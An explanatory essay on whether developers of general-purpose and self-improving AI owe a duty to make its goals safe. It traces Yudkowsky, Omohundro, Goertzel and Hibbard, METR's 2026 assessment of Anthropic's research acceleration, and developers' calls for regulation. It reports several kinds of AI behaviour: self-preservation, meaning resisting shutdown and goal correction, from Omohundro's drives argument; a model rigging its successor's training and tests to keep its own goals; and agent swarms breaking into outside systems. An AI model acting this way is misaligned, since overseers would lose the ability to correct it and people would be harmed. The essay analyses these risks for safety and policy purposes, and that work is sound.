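# The safety duties of developers of general-purpose and self-improving AI

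## What the question is and where it comes from

People who build AI systems meant to be generally intelligent, or able to improve themselves, may endanger everyone if such a system pursues the wrong goals. This raises three questions about what they owe everyone else. The first is whether they have a duty to treat the safety of the system's goals as part of their own work. The second is what that duty, if it exists, requires of them day to day. The third is whether incentives, praise and blame, or law will get the work done.

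An answer to one part doesn't settle the others. Someone might think that developers have a heavy duty but won't act on it without a statute. It is also possible to want a rule while denying that developers have any special duty, just as one can favour speed limits without believing that a fast driver on an empty road does anything wrong.

### The terms

A developer is the group that trains or designs an AI system and decides when to use or release it. "Builder" means the same.

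General-purpose AI is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and that nobody built for just one. Anthropic's Claude models are an example, because the same model can write software, summarise contracts and discuss philosophy, while a chess program only plays chess. This breadth matters for developers' safety duties because, unlike the maker of a chess program, they don't know what their system will be doing next year, so they can't make it safe by going through a list of its uses.

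Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next system, and so on. Some companies apply the phrase to any contribution AI makes to improving a model, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the phrase only for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says the company has not reached that point.

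The broad sense is more useful here, since a developer's responsibilities presumably begin while humans are still involved in the work. But anyone who uses it has to add how much the humans still do. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter in a personal capacity, distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the rails for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as anyone knows, no technology has done this yet.

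An AI's goal system is whatever in it determines what it pursues. The term's meaning has changed a good deal since people first argued about it.

### From written goals to learned ones

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design document nearly as long as a book. It used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and does not harm them once it is advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky expected such systems to go far past the human level, perhaps quickly, because they could rewrite themselves, people could add hardware to them, and transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. He therefore argued that a design must not depend on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something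 false, and should cautiously assume that nobody will be able to restrain it by force.

Without those options, safety has to come from what the system is trying to do. The goal system of 2001 was therefore meant to be deliberately engineered, with components such as injunctions and layered mistake detection, rather than written as a rulebook. Yudkowsky required that the AI be able to find the right action in situations nobody had described to it, and he wanted it to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions even where they had expressed them badly.

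The document also served as background to the Institute's shorter Guidelines, which recommended design features for developing Friendly AI. The Guidelines turned a research problem into a question about obligation by setting out what other people's projects ought to do. In May 2003 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published a critique of the Guidelines, in which he relied on law to make AI safe, rather than on developers as the Institute had.

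Nobody writes the goals of today's leading models in that way. A developer first trains a neural network to predict vast amounts of text, then trains it further on examples of good behaviour, on ratings of its answers, and on tasks where a program scores the result. Each round slightly adjusts billions of numerical weights towards whatever scored better. The resulting model tends to help, to refuse certain requests, and to keep working on a task when it meets an obstacle. The developer chooses the examples and the scores, and can write down the character it is aiming for, but it can't yet reliably tell from the weights whether training produced that character or something else that got the same scores.

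So the "goal system" of a trained model is partly a hypothesis about its behaviour. The programmer imagined in 2001 could fulfil much of the safety duty by designing well, whereas a developer in 2026 has to shape a model's dispositions indirectly and then find out what they are.

### Why goals and not some other part

Software can go wrong in many ways, so it isn't obvious that developers should have a separate duty concerning a system's goals. The usual argument for one is that people notice when faulty abilities make a system fail at tasks, whereas a system with faulty goals keeps its abilities and uses them for the wrong thing. A more capable system does this more effectively.

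Yudkowsky discussed an example of this that sceptics might raise against any short definition of friendliness. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so, killing everyone. The stated goal was harmless but left out everything the person took for granted. Yudkowsky replied that the story shocks us only because we can all see that this would be unfriendly, so an AI that fully grasped the same judgement might need no crude safeguards against it. Present-day language models readily recognise the solar-system plan as bad when asked about it, but it is an open question whether that recognition governs what they do in the middle of a long task. This is again a question about their goals rather than their understanding.

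Steve Omohundro made the more general argument in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. It applies to a system that plans ahead and has nearly any goal, such as winning at chess. The system can't win games while it is switched off, so it has reason to stay on. It also has reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it would then play less chess, which is a loss judged by its current goal. More computing power and money would help it play better, so it has reason to acquire them. None of this requires malice, or even a goal that anybody would call dangerous. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist its builders' attempts to correct it, and to gather resources that people need.

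The argument's force depends on how closely a real system resembles the planner it describes. Omohundro described tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them, which is a weaker claim than that every capable AI will try to seize power. A model has little occasion to protect itself if it handles one short request and stops, but more if it works for days towards a distant result. Training can also counteract these tendencies if it instils a strong enough willingness to accept correction, though the argument shows that this willingness won't arise by default.

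Self-improvement adds a second reason, because a model can pass a fault to its successor even without intending to. Suppose a model with a slightly wrong disposition helps write the training tasks, scoring programs and safety tests for its successor. It may shape these to preserve its own goals, as Omohundro's argument would predict, or it may simply have a blind spot that it builds into the scoring. Either way, the successor inherits the fault along with greater ability, and then helps build and check the next model. As the cycle shortens, people have less time to catch the fault. The maker of an ordinary product can recall and repair it after discovering a defect, but a model with a defect in its goals may interfere with attempts to correct it.

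### How near self-improvement is

For most of the period since 2001, this debate was about machines that did not yet exist. The figures that changed this came mostly from developers. According to Fortune, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". In the same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says Claude leads a piece of work when it completes most of the work from a high-level instruction while a human supervises.

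The index deserves some caution. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, and the index measures share of work rather than speed, so Claude could lead a quarter of the research without making it go any faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the curve, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation is weak evidence on its own because it relies on a few months of one company's self-assessment.

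A better test came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests the most capable AI models. It set out to measure whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

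In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

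That judgement rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score, Anthropic's version of one maintained by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At the estimated rate, the models gain about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

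The evidence supports some kind of speed-up far better than it supports 1.9 or any other particular figure. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the baseline too low and the ratio too high, or other companies may tune their models harder to the benchmarks. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and much research isn't like that. However, METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again.

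METR guessed, again with much uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help and about 2 times with it. Anthropic staff described AI as an assistant in most of this work. In informal polls, they put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

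The main rival explanation is compute, the processing power that developers buy in growing amounts. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If training compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before, it should add about as many points a year as it used to, so something else must account for the extra points. Hyperdimensional objects that leading developers also rely on inference compute, the power used to run finished models, for software engineering, experiment design and data generation, and that developers have expanded it enormously since METR's baseline period.

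This is a good point, but it doesn't rule out AI as the cause. Claude uses inference compute when it does research, so much of the spending pays for AI labour. The objection does show that the loop costs money to run. If the gains depend on running ever more models, they may slow when funding or the supply of chips slows. METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the conclusion.

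Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that the material could speed up other developers. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but judged that publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap. That is a serious reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement where it would want to see the data.

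In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the access revealed that the private version of the same document included a remark that the company plausibly did exceed that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

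Anthropic had given investors its own warning a few days before METR published. In an amended S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public, it disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as quoted in Hyperdimensional. The company also admitted in the filing that it had not always recognised past accelerations at once, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, and said that it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude build future frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

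Weak recursion, then, is well under way at one leading developer at least, and there is no public evidence of the strong kind anywhere.

### Four positions

In 2001, the Singularity Institute held that builders should themselves be responsible for the safety of their goal systems, with informal pressure from colleagues, supporters and the public to hold them to it. Those who side with Hibbard reply that builders will take this responsibility only when the law makes them. Others say that builders of general-purpose AI have no duties beyond those of people who make other powerful technologies. The most demanding view is that builders must not proceed until someone has shown that the planned system is safe.

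## The view that builders should answer for safety themselves, under informal pressure

Yudkowsky turned from design to policy in the last chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, where he made the Institute's case for leaving safety to builders. The case rests on claims about computers, costs and people that were guesses in 2001, but there is now some evidence about most of them.

He began by comparing risks, because he thought people faced with a danger of extinction tend to reject every option that carries any risk of it. Suppose one plan carries a 20% risk of extinction. A rival plan has a 5% chance of eliminating the risk and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk. The rival plan may feel better because it offers hope of complete safety, but its overall risk is about 86%.

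So he looked for the least dangerous order in which to develop powerful technologies, and put AI first. He thought a safe AI could help people control nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe.

### Why waiting would not help

Yudkowsky's argument against delay starts from hardware. In March 2001 a chip could do about a billion operations a second, and that number doubled every couple of years. He argued that the more computing power researchers have, the less brilliant they need to be to build an AI. He expected the required brilliance to start far above the human level and slowly fall, with AI arriving when it reached the level of the best AI project.

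Faster computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI, but he saw no reason why they should also reduce the skill needed to make its goals safe. Choosing a sound design and giving the AI the right content require a deep understanding of the problem, which faster chips don't provide. While computers are only just fast enough, anyone who can build an AI is probably clever enough to make it safe. Later, people will be able to build one without being clever enough to make it safe. He thought somebody with a machine a thousand times as powerful as a human brain might even create an AI by accident. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first becomes feasible.

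This is a good reason not to delay research on safe goals, but a weaker reason not to delay building AI, because understanding can improve with time even if faster chips don't improve it. If builders waited ten years while safety researchers kept working, the researchers would know more, but the least careful builder would also have much faster computers. The argument against waiting depends on which change would matter more, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate of that.

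### What safety would cost a project

Yudkowsky predicted that even a project racing towards self-improvement would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on safe goals as on the rest of the AI. If the rest took 100 programmers a year, safe goals would take at most ten more, and a careful project with 110 programmers would keep pace with a careless one with 100. Rival projects often differ in funding or talent by far more than that, so a builder would gain very little by skipping the safety work.

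This estimate matters a great deal because informal pressure works best when the sacrifice is small. Colleagues might shame a project into hiring ten more people, but they would find it much harder to persuade it to double its costs while a rival caught up.

Yudkowsky limited the estimate to the period when builders have enough computing power for AI but not a vast surplus. With a surplus, they could use directed evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that score best, varies them and repeats the process, without anyone having to understand the resulting programs. He thought this would make safe goals somewhat harder to achieve. He also thought the search could run so fast that teaching the AI good goals would take up most of the programmers' effort, so any project that cheated by skipping that work would finish first. He wrote that humanity might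 survive a race between ten first-rank projects, but not one between a hundred.

The more projects there are, the less likely it is that all of them will do the safety work. If each project has a 95% chance of doing it, independently of the others, the chance that all do it is about 60% with ten projects but less than 1% with a hundred. The 95% is only illustrative, since he gave no figure, but any probability short of near-certainty has a similar effect.

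Yudkowsky also saw a limit on how long builders could pause for safety. If an AI began to improve itself very quickly, its builders might want it to slow down while they caught up on safety. He wanted this slowdown to be short compared with the differences in speed between projects, because otherwise a careless rival would overtake. On this view, a builder with a two-month lead would lose it by pausing for six months, even if the safety work took few programmer-hours.

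### Why judgement and not a list of requirements

Yudkowsky saw talent as the existing force for safety, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem of safe goals. He trusted that process more than a legislature or a committee to choose the right theory.

He did want others to press builders, but informally, and he explained why with a comparison from programming. Modular code consists of separate parts that a programmer can understand and change one at a time. If a law required modular code, programmers who understood the idea would try to write it anyway, and could get better at it from books and teachers. The law could force the rest to write code that looks modular, but the parts would probably still depend on each other in ways that defeat the purpose.

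Yudkowsky thought an inspector checking for a safe goal system could perhaps confirm that a project had included a listed feature, but not that the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained to the AI why its goals were right. He added that AI had a long record of systems that only superficially resembled what their developers claimed to copy. Some were advertised as having the "same" architecture as the human brain but had the architecture of an earthworm's, or neurons too simplified to match even that.

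A knowledgeable colleague can judge a project's safety better than an inspector with a list. She can ask why the designers chose one approach, what they expect to go wrong and what would change their minds, and she can tell a good answer from a recited one. Yudkowsky thought lists of design features, test problems and performance measures could help her, as long as she didn't rely on them alone. If she concludes that the project doesn't understand the problem, she can refuse to join it, advise donors against it or argue with its leaders.

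This arrangement needs people who understand the problem at least as well as the builders do. Yudkowsky argued that pressure helps only insofar as those who apply it have a workable theory of safe goals. He also worried that if everyone treated all AI research as irresponsible, careful groups would be more likely to leave the field, and the lead could pass to people who cared less about safety. The pressure therefore has to fall harder on careless projects than on careful ones, and it would be difficult for the general public to apply it that selectively.

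Two years later, Yudkowsky stressed understanding even more strongly in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), an emailed reply to Hibbard. He wrote that he knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them from scratch. He would be astonished to get the method across even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly and gave it a great deal of time, and he had little or no hope for the "vaguely interested and casually agreeable". But social pressure most easily produces casual agreement. A company worried about criticism can hire a safety team and publish a statement of principles without reaching the understanding he had in mind, much as the reluctant programmer produces code that only looks modular.

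### Helping the careful projects

Yudkowsky's main recommendation was selective support. He argued that people who want one technology to arrive before another should nearly always speed up the one they prefer. A ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, whereas a donor who funds one safety researcher gets that researcher's work even if nobody else contributes, and a thousand such donors get a thousand researchers. The Institute followed this policy by starting its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to take up the subject and spreading its theory as widely as it could.

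However, selective support leaves the careless projects running. It protects people from those projects only if the careful project finishes first and its AI can then deal with whatever the others build, or if the others copy the careful project's methods. Yudkowsky hoped for both outcomes. He expected a Friendly AI to help with every later technological danger, and he had a plan for getting the methods to rivals.

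The Institute would employ at least one adviser, whom Yudkowsky called a "Friendship Evangelist", to help other projects with their goal systems. The adviser would have full access to the Institute's safety research. Because commercial projects would fear for their trade secrets, the adviser would take no part in building the Institute's AI, and so could sign any non-disclosure agreement a rival wanted. Yudkowsky was the Institute's only available expert at the time, but he couldn't do the job because he expected to lead its programming. He hoped projects would openly share anything the adviser learned about safety that didn't reveal secrets.

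He imagined an emergency in which a project found its AI improving at runaway speed. He wanted the project to call the adviser, and the adviser to tell no one else, not even him, because he feared that a public panic would make things worse.

The plan's great merit is that it gives a rival a reason to accept help. But an adviser bound to silence can't warn the public that a project is careless, so the plan gives up some informal pressure in return for access. METR made a similar trade when it let Anthropic redact its report. However, METR was there to assess the company and could at least state its conclusions, whereas the adviser in the 2001 plan was there to help.

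By 2013, when the Institute had been renamed MIRI, Yudkowsky seemed to doubt that it could help AI projects that cared little about safety. *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, records him as saying that he had never held out much hope of walking up to a random project about to destroy the world and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the results would be useful to a project that already showed a reasonable level of concern, but he put that level "way, way beyond" what he then saw in AI projects.

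### Biasing the odds

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had warmly praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also left safety largely to builders, and they thought governments were very unlikely to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for general-purpose AI. But they aimed to make a friendly AI significantly more likely than not, rather than to guarantee one, because a proof that an AI will be friendly would need major advances in mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness that moral philosophers have never managed to supply, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world.

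Several of their nine proposals concern how to raise an AI. They wanted builders to make it capable of several kinds of ethical learning, from following an argument to forming good habits. Builders would then teach it in stages, as one teaches a child to share before discussing justice. They also wanted its top-level goals to be stable. They hoped that a community of AIs with similar values would correct any member that went wrong, but conceded that this would fail if one member suddenly became much more powerful than the rest.

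Of Goertzel and Pitt's proposals, the one about self-improvement bears most directly on today's developers. They wanted the early stages of the process to go relatively slowly, with a great deal of human involvement. An AI that rewrites itself in isolation could drift a long way before anyone noticed, so they wanted it to have a built-in motive to consult people and other AIs about each change. They accepted that this would be slower than letting the AI run alone, and noted that it is almost the opposite of the common suggestion to lock a dangerous AI in a box.

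They also wanted builders to develop advanced AI sooner, for a reason that resembles Yudkowsky's point about hardware. Turning an idea into a working system takes longer on today's computers than it would on computers ten years from now, so an early start gives people more time to revise their ethical theories at each stage. If serious work starts late, builders with powerful tools and little interest in ethics can rush ahead.

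But early progress attracts money, which buys the faster hardware that was supposed to come later. In 2012 they could write that practical work was in no danger of outrunning ethical theory, though few people would say so after METR's findings at Anthropic.

Goertzel and Pitt disagreed with the Institute about secrecy. They worked on OpenCog, an open-source project, and distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. Open code lets outsiders find mistakes, which suits a system of informal pressure, but it also lets a malicious group copy the work. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they couldn't weigh these effects rigorously. The Institute had co-founded OpenCog and later came to prefer closed development, so even a supporter who picks a project carefully may later disagree with its developers about what is safe.

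### How the premises fared

Yudkowsky was right that computing power would make AI easier to build, but less right about who would benefit. In 2003 Hibbard predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, rather than on researchers' desktops. The prominence of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on huge amounts of computing power, fits Hibbard's prediction better than the idea that insight alone would decide who succeeds.

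These companies may well employ many of the best researchers, since they can pay for talent as well as chips. But their lead is then no longer good evidence of unusual understanding, because it may come from money. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2001, writing that if funding turned out to matter much more than brilliance, safety would depend on how widely the AI community had accepted a workable theory of safe goals. No such theory exists for trained models, whose developers can't yet reliably tell what goals training has produced.

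Talent doesn't guarantee attention to the danger either, and his own book has an example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could improve its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky thought there had been a tiny risk of runaway self-improvement when Lenat first switched it on. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered that risk, though the people involved were extremely able. The physicists on the Manhattan Project, who were also extremely able, took seriously the chance of igniting the atmosphere, which they allegedly put at three in a million, and some of them wrote a paper on it.

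The cost estimate has held up least well, because ordinary practice is now closer to its exception, directed evolution, than to its rule. Training a neural network isn't directed evolution, since the computer works out which way to adjust each weight instead of trying random variants. But both use a great deal of computing power to find a system that scores well, without anyone designing its goals, which is the feature that worried Yudkowsky.

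The share of staff and computing power that a developer gives to safety would be only a rough test of the tenfold estimate. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count that work as safety or as product development. A small share might also mean either that safety takes few resources, as he predicted, or that the company neglects it.

Programmer-hours may be the wrong measure anyway. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year, which is very little for a large company. The larger burden on Anthropic was the risk of exposing its methods to rivals. Delay is a burden too, and if the pace really has doubled, a three-month pause now gives up as much progress as a six-month pause did before.

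Yudkowsky also expected, and hoped, that the projects closest to rapid self-improvement would be pursuing it deliberately and would be more safety-aware than the rest. Anthropic's conduct gives this some support, since it publishes its index of Claude's research and let METR assess it. But Yudkowsky had also advised commercial projects with a serious chance of passing the human level to build each safeguard one step before they needed it. Anthropic says it doesn't always notice an acceleration at once, which makes this advice hard to follow. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether the projects closest to rapid self-improvement are more careful than others.

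Informal pressure also depends on what builders disclose. Critics could press Anthropic on the difference between its public and private accounts of its speed-up only after METR had seen both. The company's warning to investors appeared in a filing that American law requires.

Even some people at the Institute came to think that colleagues' judgement was not enough of a check on builders. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey whose first author worked there, listed regulation among the most promising responses for the medium term.

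## The view that only law will make builders take responsibility

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI is the Singularity Institute), objected that Yudkowsky relied on the best researchers to make AI safe, when the researchers wouldn't be the ones deciding. He argued that the largest AIs would be the most dangerous, and that they would get their values from the corporations and governments that built them. A corporation would want its AI to pursue profit and a government would want political and military power, whatever their employees might prefer.

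Hibbard accepted that individuals would make the breakthroughs and that many of them would want AI to serve everybody. But he saw no way for them to keep control of their ideas, since wealthy organisations could read the published work, hire the researchers or buy the results. A government could also take over. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) gives the example of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the US government threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised the work.

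Hibbard thought the Institute's Guidelines would do little to restrain such organisations because their most important words were undefined. Several recommendations on how an AI should learn its own top-level goal used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without giving a standard for applying them. A company that sells subscriptions could claim to follow the recommendations while counting as "good" whatever keeps its customers paying. Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness didn't solve this problem, because only a superintelligent AI that knew most humans very well could work out what it meant. Until then, the programmers, and therefore their employers, would choose the values that guided the AI's learning.

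Hibbard therefore wanted a strong public movement that would push governments to regulate AI, and an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the laws that stop powerful organisations from selling dangerous cars and household chemicals or polluting the environment. In such cases a company saves money by being careless and other people bear much of the harm, so its good intentions are a poor safeguard. He later drafted a regulation at the Institute's request.

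### The exchange of May 2003

Yudkowsky answered within a day. He thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong danger, because few people want to destroy the world and the real risk was that somebody would do it by accident. He argued that a corporation trying to build a profit-seeking AI wouldn't understand the problem well enough to make any goal work as intended, so the AI would do something nobody had asked for. Anyone who did know how to give an AI any chosen set of values could, he thought, just as easily give it fair ones. So Yudkowsky saw nothing for voters to decide, and compared a fight over the AI's values to a fight over "who gets to commit suicide".

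Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky that he had never promised that law would make AI safe, only that without a successful political movement unsafe AI was "a sure thing". He pointed out that government workers already regulate the design of nuclear plants, which is also complicated. He also insisted that there was something to vote on, because an AI that maximised profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory might kill a great many people.

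Both dangers are real, and they are less separate than either man suggested. If a company cuts its safety testing from ten weeks to two to sell a model sooner, any resulting accident has a selfish cause. Hibbard came close to this point in his later answer to Yudkowsky and others, when he warned that even well-meaning institutions might "fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives". This is the most defensible form of his case, because it holds even if nobody is malicious and the AI doesn't reliably do what its owner wants. He also put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, but he gave no calculation to support that.

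In a note added to his critique after the debate, Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process, rooted in contempt for the general public. This reminded him of arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He warned that movements that claim to serve humanity but despise ordinary people always lead to misery once they have power.

Yudkowsky's reply of 10 May predates that note, but it gives a reason for bypassing politics other than contempt. He wanted an AI that represented the whole species and could improve morally as people do, so that no programmer or single civilisation would fix its values permanently. He also doubted that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe, though he had an equally low opinion of most people who might build one. This is a reasonable answer to the accusation about motives, but it leaves the worry about power, because the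 public would still have to take the programmers' word that their method was fair.

Ben Goertzel suggested that the main disagreement was about speed. Some people in the discussion expected a "hard takeoff", in which a radical insight lets one AI improve itself so fast that nobody has time to respond. Others expected a "soft takeoff", in which true AI comes gradually, and regulation and peer review might help. Goertzel himself expected something in between, which he didn't find very reassuring. Yudkowsky's reply supports this diagnosis, since he wrote that he was concerned with AIs capable of rapid self-improvement and might write off the others as ordinary politics.

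Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and a runaway increase in their intelligence. He thought that machines would surprise and frighten people during that time, and that politicians would then act. He also thought that regulating AI in 2003 would do more harm than good, because no machine then approached real intelligence.

Events so far look more like his forecast than like a hard takeoff. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace is alarming, but that pace still leaves time to hold hearings and draft bills. The time may be short, though. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

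### The five-billion-dollar computer

Hibbard's forecast of five-billion-dollar computers was close. In 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 AI chips. At around $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $6 billion, not counting the buildings, cooling and power.

He also expected the dangerous AIs to be those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. Lawmakers now have a similar worry on a smaller scale, and one of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 covers children who use companion chatbots.

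He was less accurate about who the owners would be. In 2005 he named Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government among the well-funded competitors that a small institute couldn't hope to beat. Google is one of the leading developers, but he didn't foresee that researchers might found companies that became wealthy. Amodei started out as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and now runs a company that listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece.

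If researchers own the machine, their ideals may matter more than Hibbard allowed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they matter enough. He thinks Amodei's fears are sincere but less important to him than his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, cites his statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. So the profit motive doesn't settle every decision, contrary to what Hibbard's account suggests, but the public has to rely mostly on the company to learn when it has put other aims ahead of profit.

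### Why developers now ask for laws that bind them

In 2005, Hibbard also asked the Institute what would prevent other people from creating superintelligent minds by another method if its system decided that nobody should create them. Leading developers now say they face the same difficulty.

AI companies haven't always wanted regulation. In March 2025, Axios reported that the top companies had moved from begging for it to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. By September 2026, OpenAI had reversed itself and endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

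Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's reasons on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work it couldn't make safe, but said that technical work inside individual companies wouldn't be enough. He said developers also needed shared standards for when to slow down, and that at present they largely set their own rules. He added that a technical lead has little commercial value if people don't trust the technology enough to use it.

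The call also came at an awkward time for the company. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* connects it with several incidents in which developers' models had broken into outside systems during testing, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Lehane attributed the change of mind about the Californian bills to a recent jump in capabilities. The timing doesn't show that the reasons are bad, because a company may need to reassure the public and also believe what it says.

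*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published three days later, committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access, whether or not other companies did the same. But Amodei said Anthropic could not set common limits on the pace of progress by itself. Besides the acceleration, he worried most about the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic could not prevent such an attack by another company's models, however careful it was with its own.

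Amodei had long hoped that good examples would spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "race to the top".

This probably works well for a practice that rivals can copy easily, such as publishing a risk report. It should work much less well for slowing down, because a rival gains ground by refusing to copy it. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a field where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months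 apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it. Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A waiting period that applied to every American developer would delay them all but leave their order roughly unchanged.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that refused could endanger the public. Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's Asia-Pacific policy work, said on 3 December that the company's voluntary steps should eventually become law to set a minimum standard for everyone, according to Rediff.

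Developers may also need legal permission to cooperate. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will require government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint slowdown could resemble such an agreement. In 2003 Yudkowsky was confident that anyone able to create a Friendly AI would find a way to cooperate, because such a person would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. But the heads of rival companies in 2026 may understand the dilemma and still need a statute that allows them to cooperate.

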